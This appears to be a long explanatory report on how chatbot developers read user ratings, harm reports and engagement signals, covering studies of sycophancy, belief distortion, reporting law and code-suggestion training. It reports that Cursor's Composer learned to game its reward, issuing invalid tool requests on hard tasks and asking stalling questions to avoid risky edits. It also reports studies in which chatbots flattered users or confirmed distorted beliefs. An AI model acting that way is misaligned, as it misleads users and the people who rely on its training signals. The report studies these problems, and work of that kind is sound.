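A thumbs-up gave the researchers little new information, since crowdworkers approved of most unrated messages too. A thumbs-down was much more informative. Crowdworkers judged about 49% of disliked messages good, weighted by the number of messages in each category, compared with 82.5% of unrated ones. Agreement was highest for off-topic replies, which are easy to recognize.

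Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages that users disliked. The crowdworkers weren't necessarily right, because a user who complains that a reply is off topic knows what they meant to ask, and a stranger reading the conversation may not. The comparison measures agreement between the two groups, neither of which was systematically checking facts.

Some users were trying to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if more than 5% of its messages set off a safety classifier, and about a quarter of conversations met that threshold. Crowdworkers judged 80.9% of the liked messages in those conversations good, compared with 91.7% in the others, so most of the ratings still seemed sincere. Deliberate sabotage could do much more damage. In a simulation for *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a classifier's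 error rate rose from 4% to 31% when half of the contributors were trolls who mislabelled their data. Removing all the trolls' data brought it down to 8%.

In practice, a developer doesn't know who the trolls are. Xu and colleagues dropped users whose ratings disagreed too often with a model's predictions. This raised the accuracy of their reward model, which was trained on users' ratings, from 80.7% to 82.0%. The method is reasonable, but it can also drop sincere users with unusual taste.

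A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels scored 88.8%, and adding users' ratings, which were about four times as numerous, raised the score to 89.2%. The test favoured the crowdworkers' labels because it consisted of the same kind of label, but the result suggests that a company with good paid labels shouldn't expect a large improvement from adding raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training the chatbot directly on users' ratings brought no significant gain. It helped more to train a reward model first and use it to label every message, including the vast majority that nobody had rated. Evaluators judged 94.4% of the improved chatbot's responses to be good, up from 85.3%, but the final reward model for this chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, was also trained on crowdworkers' labels and safety datasets, so the improvement can't be attributed to users' ratings alone.

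Later work made ratings look more usable. Han and colleagues trained a Meta model on heart reactions. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predicted thumbs-ups ranked models in much the same way as a preference reward model, but that biases such as the timing of ratings made the predictions unsafe as a direct training target. Companies also have far more ratings than eBay did in 2018. Random mistakes tend to average out in a large dataset, but more data doesn't correct for users who consistently approve of the wrong things.

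### When users approve of being misled

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined whether Claude users gave lower ratings to conversations in which the chatbot might distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They used 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The baseline rate of positive ratings was 79.8%. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

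A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Moderate and severe cases counted, and for these the larger model also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

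| What the conversation might distort | Example | Ratings where there was potential for distortion | Ratings where it appeared to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms that ordinary coincidences prove a plot against the user | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | The chatbot pronounces a partner "toxic", and the user accepts the verdict | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
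| Actions | The chatbot scripts a break-up message, and the user sends it word for word | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

People can't object to a false belief while they still hold it, which probably explains the difference in the last column. Someone who has become convinced that colleagues are spying on them thinks the chatbot has helped, while someone who regrets sending a scripted message knows that something went wrong and may come back to complain. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed separately, some users wrote that a message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

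Part of this difference also comes from the method. The classifier detects distorted actions partly through expressions of regret, which selects people who are already unhappy, and distorted beliefs partly through remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which selects people who are pleased. The result does show that a thumbs-up can accompany a harmful belief, but it is weaker evidence about how all misled users rate, because many of them leave no sign in the conversation. Distorted value judgements are probably also rare in the rated data, since 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025 contained no confirmed case.

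The finding about potential distortion doesn't depend on regret or gratitude, but it has other limits. Sharma and colleagues matched ratings to conversations, not to individual responses. If a user gave a thumbs-up to a well-written email at the end of a long chat, the analysis would count it as approval of a conversation in which the chatbot had earlier endorsed a conspiracy theory. They also had no record of how the same user would have rated a different response. Someone who fears a plot might have given a thumbs-up to kind, sceptical advice too.

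The mix of topics doesn't seem to explain the result, because the reported patterns were consistent across all domains. Timing could explain some of it. Monthly positivity rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion also became more common, especially after May 2025. If all of those conversations had come from June to October 2025 and users were indifferent to distortion, their expected positivity would be about 83%, the average for those months and three points above the baseline. Comparing conversations only with others from the same month would remove this problem.

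Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, a reward model that learns from preferences between responses, would favour distortion. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a distorting reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each. The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards.

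A standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, didn't change the share of distorting responses much as N increased. The share fell when the researchers deliberately selected against distortion, which shows that better responses were often available. So the standard model didn't show the strong preference for distortion that the thumbs data might suggest, but it didn't protect users from distortion either. The test used synthetic prompts, and the model that graded the responses was noisy, sometimes grading responses differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

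The contrast between the two results has at least two possible explanations. One is that people who come to a chatbot for validation may rate more generously. This could affect the thumbs data, which compare different people with different problems, but not the preference-model test, which compares responses to the same prompt. The other is that users do prefer these responses, and that a model trained for honesty and harmlessness doesn't fully reflect their preferences. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign different responses to similar people.

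### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They first showed that sycophancy was common. The 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions, on average, 49% more often than humans did. In a set of Reddit disputes where the community had decided that the user was in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51% of the time. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, Cheng describes a person who left their rubbish on the branches of a tree because the park had no bins, and replies that assured them this was perfectly reasonable.

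The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

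The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
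| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering advice about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. After the live chat, those who had talked to the flattering model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

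Random assignment addresses the main weakness of the thumbs data. Generous raters were equally likely to get either version, and everyone who completed the study gave a rating, including people who wouldn't have pressed a thumbs button. The experiments therefore suggest that some of the extra approval is due to the response itself. The effect on thumbs ratings in a real product is unclear, because half a point on a seven-point scale might not turn many thumbs-downs into thumbs-ups.

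The size of the effects also depends on the comparison. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap may therefore reflect dislike of a chatbot that condemned them. The disapproving reply matched the Reddit community's view in the imagined disputes, but nobody had established who was right in the live chats, and a model instructed to find fault with everyone must sometimes have been unfair. The researchers measured willingness to make amends shortly after the conversation, so the results don't show how many people did.

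In the preprint, participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. Asking users to be more objective would therefore have done little to correct the ratings of people who hadn't noticed the flattery.

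## Reading flags and reports

A user who flags a response usually names a category, such as self-harm or privacy, and asks the company to act. A reviewer can check the report against a written policy, which is rarely possible with a thumbs-down. But the user has probably never read the policy, and the report is often wrong.

### From the button to the reviewer

According to OpenAI, a user reports a ChatGPT response by pressing thumbs-down, tapping "Select an issue", choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts. Anyone who gives up after the first press leaves an ordinary thumbs-down at most, so some thumbs-downs in the logs may be unfinished reports. People who don't connect the thumbs with safety may not find this option, like the eBay participants who searched the menus instead. Shared conversations and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users build) have a separate "Report"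 option, and users can also report through a web form.

Filling in the form in Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* takes much more than two taps. Users choose a category, paste the conversation's address, describe the content, explain why it breaks the law or Mistral's rules, select a country and confirm that all this is true. They must also give a name and email address, except when reporting child sexual abuse material. Reviewers get far better evidence this way, but probably from fewer people. Someone whose conversation was about suicide or an affair may not want to attach their name to it.

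OpenAI uses automated systems and a trained team to review reports, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Reviewers first compare the content with the company's own terms and policies. If it complies and the reporter has alleged that it breaks the law, they then assess whether it does, according to OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024. Reviewers sometimes find a violation in a different category from the one the user chose, and they close some reports without action (OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*). A developer who wants to train on reports should therefore store the user's category and the reviewer's separately. The developer also shouldn't treat "closed without action" as a label for a safe response, since it may only mean that no rule covered the problem.

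People who report a chatbot's response may never learn what happened, and those who hear nothing have little reason to report again. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin in September 2025 and reported 20 ChatGPT responses about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders through the web form. After two weeks they had received one reply, which didn't identify the report it was answering. OpenAI may have reviewed the other 19 reports without replying. For reports under British law, it aims to finish its review within 10 business days and writes back only if it needs or has more information, according to its document *UK Online Safety Act*.

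### What a confirmed report can become

Suppose a reviewer confirms that a response gave a dangerous crash diet to a 13-year-old. The company could use the report in several ways.

| Use | What the company would do | What companies document |
|---|---|---|
| Removal or restriction | Disable a shared link, withdraw a custom GPT or ban an account | OpenAI lists these measures in detail |
| Filter rule | Block similar requests or responses, or stop the chatbot from relying on a bad website | OpenAI may apply filters against unreliable sources; Google tells app developers to let reports inform their filtering |
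| Classifier label | Add the response to the examples that teach a program to detect harmful text | Neither OpenAI nor Mistral describes this on its reporting page |
| Test case | Save the conversation and check whether the next model gives the same diet | Neither describes this either |
| Training example | Train the model to avoid such a response | Mistral may use reported content to help prevent the same illegal content from recurring, but does not specify the method |

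Removing reported content is a practice from social media, where a harmful post has an author and an audience. It does little about a private chatbot answer, which the company's own model wrote. If a chatbot gives a teenager a crash diet, deleting that answer doesn't stop the model from writing it for the next teenager. A single confirmed report is probably best used as a test case, because one example is enough to check a new model but far too little to train on. The closest documented case of complaints becoming training data is OpenAI's use of feedback on non-factual answers for GPT-4, which was ordinary feedback rather than reports of harm.

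### Duties to accept reports

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy for Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Developers should then use the reports to inform filtering and moderation. The policy covers chatbots and image generators, but exempts productivity apps that add AI to an existing feature, such as suggested email drafts, and apps that only summarise existing documents. It applies only to apps distributed through Google Play, so it does not cover a chatbot that exists only as a website.

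EU law has a comparable duty, but it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot's private answers. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires hosting services to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) describes hosting as storing information that users provide. A custom GPT or a shared conversation fits that description fairly well, but an answer the company's model has just written for one person fits it poorly.

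The companies' own practice doesn't settle whether the Digital Services Act covers chatbot answers. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page links to a reporting form "pursuant to Article 16", and CCDH used the form to report ordinary answers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as falling under the act.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Whether it will ever designate the chat function separately is still open. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027. These duties may well push OpenAI to study user reports, but they don't require it to accept them.

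Even where Article 16 applies, it covers only illegal content. A wrong dose of paracetamol syrup can be dangerous without being illegal, and it isn't obviously "offensive" under Google's rule either. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report serious incidents to authorities, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains. Companies can report only the incidents they know about, and the researchers found little work on how to help the public report them.

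### What flags catch and what they miss

Flags are best at catching failures that surprise the user. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguished harm that users do to others with AI, harm from relying on wrong answers, and unrequested content that is undesirable in itself. Their example of unrequested content is an avatar app that produced nude images when women uploaded selfies. A user who receives such an image sees the problem immediately and has good reason to report it. A severe failure like this can also be so rare that the company never sees it in testing.

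People notice problems that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. These were incidents in running cloud services, and many probably had nothing to do with harmful answers, so the figure doesn't measure the share of harmful responses that users would catch. In a closer parallel, clinicians in a hospital system could comment on an AI tool that writes up appointments, and their comments revealed types of error that might affect patient safety. Most chatbot users lack the expertise that let the clinicians recognise those errors.

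Users rarely flag harmful responses they asked for. CCDH's researchers got some of their 20 responses by adding "This is for a presentation", and reported them because that was their job. A real 13-year-old who wanted the diet would not have reported it, and neither would a man who got instructions for reading his ex-partner's messages.

Users also can't flag harm they don't notice, such as the double dose of syrup. A parent who found out later would still have to decide whether an arithmetic mistake is a "Safety or Legal concern".

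Third parties often can't report a response because they never see the chat. This is true of a user's ex-partner, and of a professor whom a chatbot falsely accuses of harassment in a stranger's conversation. Mistral's form requires the conversation's address, which they don't have. A company could accept reports without the address, but it would then struggle to find the response or check that it existed.

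### False and coordinated reports

Some people file false reports by mistake, for instance because they think any swearing breaks the rules, while others do it deliberately. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that people still exploit the US copyright-complaint system, and warns that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit both that system and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA lets platforms act against people who misuse reporting, according to Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024).

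Chatbots give people new reasons to file false reports. Because OpenAI may filter unreliable sources after a report, a business could report a competitor's website to try to stop ChatGPT from citing it. A political group could report every answer that mentions its opponents' arguments. These campaigns can succeed if a developer relies on the number of reports, so it should group near-identical reports and have a reviewer judge the response itself. Adversarial thumbs ratings are a similar problem, but a false report can do more damage if the company acts on it automatically.

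Even without a campaign, false reports can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million responses, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. If users report 5% of the harmful responses and 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones, they will file 50 true reports and about 100 false ones.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | About 100 | About 9,998,900 | 9,999,000 |
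| Total | About 150 | About 9,999,850 | 10,000,000 |

*Precision*, the share of reports that are true, is 50 out of 150, or a third. *Recall*, the share of harmful responses that users report, is 5%. Users in this example rarely report harmless responses, but there are so many harmless responses that even a tiny error rate produces 100 false reports. A campaign that added 300 more false reports would cut precision to 11% and leave recall unchanged.

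Flags are still an excellent guide to what reviewers should read. A random response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, while a reported one has a 1 in 3 chance. Reviewers would find about 50 harmful responses by reading 150 reports, but they would have to read about half a million randomly sampled responses to find as many.

The absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a response is safe. Removing every reported response lowers the rate of harm only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,500. If a developer trained a classifier with reported responses labelled harmful and all the others labelled safe, the classifier would learn to detect what people complain about. Of the 1,000 harmful responses, 950 would be labelled safe, and those 950 would resemble one another because they come disproportionately from users who wanted the harmful answer or couldn't recognise it as harmful.

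A useful classifier needs safe examples that look similar to the harmful ones. Nearly all unflagged responses are harmless, but the missed harm is concentrated in the topics these examples come from. If 400 of the 950 missed harmful responses are among 2,000 unflagged answers about extreme dieting, a "safe" example from that topic has a 1 in 5 chance of being harmful, so someone has to check these examples.

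A real developer can measure precision by reviewing the reports, but can't calculate recall from reports alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that companies could estimate how often harm occurs by analysing a small sample of conversations. At the rate in this example, a random sample of 10,000 responses would contain about one harmful response, which is too few for a reliable estimate. They also suggested having AI select conversations on risky topics for people to judge, which is more practical. The developer would also need to sample some conversations the AI didn't select, because otherwise the estimate would omit any harm the AI missed.

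### Complaints outside the product

Users also complain in public. For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They used a language model to extract the risks that users described and sort them into seven categories from a US government framework. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 87% of a 200-item sample.

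The most common complaints were about validity and reliability, meaning that chatbots got things wrong or didn't work properly. Safety and fairness came up more with GPT, privacy with Gemini, and security with Claude. Li and colleagues call these patterns "risk fingerprints". They may reflect the users as much as the products, since a chatbot popular with programmers will get more posts about security. The sample also favours problems that other Reddit users find interesting, because the researchers collected top-ranking posts. The study's categories are useful for designing a reporting form, but its results can't show which chatbot is safest.

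Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched reviews of the companion chatbot Replika, some of whose users had complained of unwanted sexual messages. They collected 154,315 reviews from Google Play, removed very short and long ones, and used a sentiment classifier to select 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 marked 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. People then checked the 1,040 and found 240 false positives, which left 800.

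The 800 complaints are about 2.3% of the remaining negative reviews. This figure doesn't measure the share of Replika users who experienced harassment, because most users never write a review. The number of complaints in the reviews is also uncertain. The researchers checked every review GPT-3.5 marked, so its precision of 77% is well established. But they didn't check the reviews it rejected, except in a sample of 500 reviews used to compare it with human annotators. The length limit may also have removed some of the most detailed accounts.

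The content of the complaints is more informative than their number. In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users described persistent misbehaviour, such as advances that continued after they had objected. Another 85 reviews (10.6%) described failed safety measures, for instance when Replika ignored the relationship setting a user had chosen. A flag on a single message would record one unwanted advance but not the user's earlier objection. Report forms for companion chatbots should therefore let users mark a stretch of conversation or say that a problem keeps happening.

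### Adding reports together

Many similar bad experiences with an AI system suggest a fault, though any one of them may be a fluke. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting individual reports about a system, analysing them together over time, and acting when a pattern appears. The AI company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity could run such a scheme. The company would have the best data and could fix the model, but could also hide the findings. An outside body could apply public or legal pressure but would know little beyond what the reports contained.

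Dai and colleagues' main model is VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Its staff look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. The US database of complaints about banks instead forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from its data, but outside researchers found troubling trends in the complaints that the process wasn't designed to find. A chatbot company that closes reports one at a time could also miss patterns.

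The main difficulty is unknown exposure. The number of reports $R$ depends on the number of responses $N$, the share that are harmful $h$, and the probability $p$ that a user reports a harmful response. Ignoring false reports,

$$R = N \times h \times p.$$

If reports about medical answers double, the answers may have become worse, more people may be asking medical questions, or a news story may have prompted more users to report. Dai and colleagues give an example from Reddit, where posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Without usage data, nobody can infer from the posts how common such use was.

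The proposal suggests ways to work with this uncertainty, though it doesn't remove it. An administrator can accept the reports as they are and treat the results as leads, check a subset of reports to learn about reporting habits, or assume a limit on how much reporting rates vary. The same team's fairness-auditing method in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) makes an assumption of this kind and tests for disproportionate harm as reports arrive, while controlling the risk of a false alarm.

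Suppose a new model version writes 20% of responses but attracts 60% of reports. Each of its responses is then six times as likely to draw a report as one from the older versions. If its users are at most twice as likely to report a given harm, then harm must be at least three times as common in the new version. This conclusion depends on the assumed limit on reporting and on the new version's share of responses, which OpenAI would know for ChatGPT but a charity collecting reports would not.

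Reports also need enough detail for analysts to divide them into groups. Early case studies suggested that COVID-19 vaccines raised the general risk of myocarditis, a heart inflammation. Later analysis of VAERS reports indicated that the risk rose only in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by group from the start would have shown this sooner. For a chatbot, it might be useful to group reports by language, age band, model version and type of request.

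### What companies publish about reports

Hosting services in the EU must publish how many notices of illegal content they received, what they did about them and how long they took, according to *Obligations for providers of hosting services* by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic publish these disclosures as standardised data files. OpenAI counts notices under the category that the reporter alleged, so its category totals are allegations, not confirmed violations. Its median response time for a broad category is the median of the subcategories' medians, so a subcategory with 3 reports counts as much as one with 3,000.

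Anthropic's and OpenAI's main transparency pages highlight figures that are mostly about what users did, and neither page gives a worldwide count of users' reports about harmful responses. For January to June 2026, Anthropic lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals, 42,000 of them successful. For the same period, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation.

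To turn report counts into a rate, outsiders would also need to know the number of responses. OpenAI publishes an EU audience figure for ChatGPT's search feature, which averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to September 2026. But its notices also cover ordinary chats, custom GPTs, forum posts and videos, and one user may receive thousands of responses. Dividing the notices by that audience would give a very poor measure of how often ChatGPT's answers cause harm.

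## Reading engagement signals

Most people never rate or report a chatbot's answer, but they all do something after getting one, such as writing back, copying the text or closing the app. The log records these actions without anyone having to ask for feedback. The actions are hard to interpret, because people do the same things after good answers as after bad ones.

| What the log shows | A case where it means success | A case where it means failure |
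|---|---|---|
| A reply | A student follows an explanation of fractions and asks for a harder problem | A cook who wanted grams got cups and has to ask again |
| A regeneration | Someone naming a cat likes the first ten names and wants ten more | A translation left out a sentence |
| A copy | A tenant pastes a letter into an email and sends it | A historian pastes an invented quotation into a message to warn colleagues |
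| An accepted code suggestion | A programmer accepts a line and keeps it | A programmer accepts a line because repairing it looks quicker than typing, then deletes most of it |
| A switch of model | A user gets a good outline from a fast model and picks a slower one for the detailed calculation | The fast model got the sum wrong |
| A short session | A traveller learns which plug fits Danish sockets and leaves | The traveller gets an essay on the history of sockets and goes to a search engine |
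| A return three days later | A gardener whose tomatoes recovered asks about beans | The tomatoes are worse, and the gardener asks again |

A single action rarely shows whether a user was satisfied, but a sequence of actions can help. Someone who copies an answer and leaves probably got what they wanted, while someone who regenerates it twice and leaves probably didn't. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) applies this idea to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. A language model receives the query, the summary and the user's actions in chronological order, then writes a satisfaction score and a reason for it. The reason shows a reviewer which actions the score relied on, but even a plausible explanation of why someone left is still a guess.

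### Accepting code suggestions

Programmers' reactions to suggested code are among the easier signals to interpret, because programmers have to work with the result. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts and suggests the next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on what programmers accept and reject.

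In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model gains by showing it only when $p$ is above 25%. This kind of training needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, not an older model's. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll one out and collect data for the next step.

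The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Given the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions would be 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01 times as high, or almost unchanged. The acceptance rate rose because the model withheld suggestions that people would have rejected. This is useful because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

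Rejections are harder to record than acceptances, because many people reject a suggestion by ignoring it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same training loop, which logs a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spends twelve seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it, the system has already logged a rejection. Training on such labels could favour short suggestions that people can check quickly.

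Programmers may accept a suggestion before they know whether the code works. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new model behind its Copilot assistant, and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Code that programmers keep is better evidence of a good suggestion than code they accept, because they have had time to run it, but they may still keep code with a security hole for years.

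Cursor later extended its method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' reactions, updates the model and tests it before release. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

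The same training produced two cases of reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts weren't penalized. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. In response, Cursor began counting invalid requests as failures and changed the reward for edits.

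Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for reward hacking to succeed, because they are trying to get something done and will complain when it doesn't work. This is persuasive for code, where failures are often obvious. The researchers also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but for most uses of a chatbot, the difficulty is ensuring that it does.

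### Switching models and coming back

OpenAI trained GPT-5's router partly on users' switches between models. If someone gets a quick answer and then puts the same question to a slower reasoning model, the router can learn that such questions need more thought. But people also switch for reasons other than answer quality. After GPT-5 replaced earlier models in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that users missed the ones that had served as friends, therapists and romantic partners. If someone returned to an old model for companionship, the router could wrongly learn that the new model's answer was poor. OpenAI also trained the router on measured correctness, which doesn't depend on why users switch.

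A user's decision not to switch models is equally hard to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder. Free users who hadn't chosen these models themselves may have preferred fast answers, or they may not have known when a slower model would help. In December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its Go plan, and told WIRED that feedback showed they preferred the standard chat. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives a different motive in its title, and the usage figures are consistent with both explanations.

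In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which suggests it was not trying to lengthen them. It treats return visits, whether daily or monthly, as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

Whether a user returns is probably a better measure than session length. A gimmick can prolong a session, but a user who feels the time was wasted may not come back. However, a return is hard to attribute to any one response. If a user sends 60 messages one week and returns the next, a developer who labels all 60 responses as successes will mislabel the bad ones. Return rates are therefore more suitable for comparing two versions of a model in an A/B test than for labelling individual responses.

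People also return out of habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot every day and others to play word games. Of the 65 people in each group who completed a follow-up survey, 14 in the chatbot group had used the chatbot again after the study ended, and 40 in the other group had gone back to the word games. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots, at least for people who didn't choose to have a companion. It also shows that return rates are a poor measure of usefulness, because they would rank the word games well above the chatbot.

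Frequent chatbot use can accompany harm, although the evidence is weak. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used companion chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. The indirect associations were tiny (−0.02 to −0.03), and the direct association was not significant. The study did not assign people to use a chatbot, so unhappiness or another circumstance may have led to both the heavy use and the lower well-being.

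### Choosing responses that get replies

If people who get good answers keep talking, a developer could improve a chatbot by choosing responses that are likely to get a reply. Pang, Roller and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023.

The researchers labelled each chatbot message by what the user did next. In one version, a message counted as good if the user replied at all. In others, the reply had to reach a certain length, or express positive sentiment or joy according to an automatic classifier. For each definition, they trained a small model to predict the label from the conversation so far. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate responses, and the system used the one that the small model scored highest.

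Five crowdworkers compared each chosen response with one from the ordinary BlenderBot. The net win rate below is the percentage of comparisons the chosen responses won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5 classified the behaviour of the responses, and its classifications matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| How the response was chosen | Net win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic questions |
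|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| BlenderBot's own probability | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more ("joy and length") | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

Selecting for replies did not improve the responses in the crowdworkers' judgement, and it made them more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may provoke the user into replying again. The second row shows that picking one response out of 20 doesn't raise controversy by itself.

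Selecting for joy halved the rate of controversial responses and beat the ordinary chatbot by a statistically significant margin. It also raised the share of off-topic questions from 3% to 8%, perhaps because a friendly question keeps a conversation going. Less controversy isn't always better, since Pang and colleagues point out that it could prevent people from discussing injustice or a bad day.

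The size of these changes is uncertain. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 responses per method. With samples that small, chance could plausibly produce the rise from 17% to 24.5%, but it is less likely to explain the fall to 8.5%. Pang and colleagues also didn't release the new versions to users, so they couldn't check whether responses chosen to get more replies did so.

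### Meta's social chatbots

Meta tested its models on users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al., March 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight to users one after another until spring 2025.

The aim throughout was engagement, which they measured in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which a user was active during the test week. *Depth* is total activity, such as messages sent, averaged over the users who were active at all:

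$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{total activity of all users}}{\text{number of users with any activity}}.$$

Depth can mislead when read alone, because the number of users in the average can change. Suppose 50 keen users send 10 messages each and 50 casual users send 2 each, an average of 6. If a new version drives away half of the casual users and changes nothing else, the average rises to 7.3, a 22% increase. Breadth would fall, so it matters that Nie and colleagues report both.

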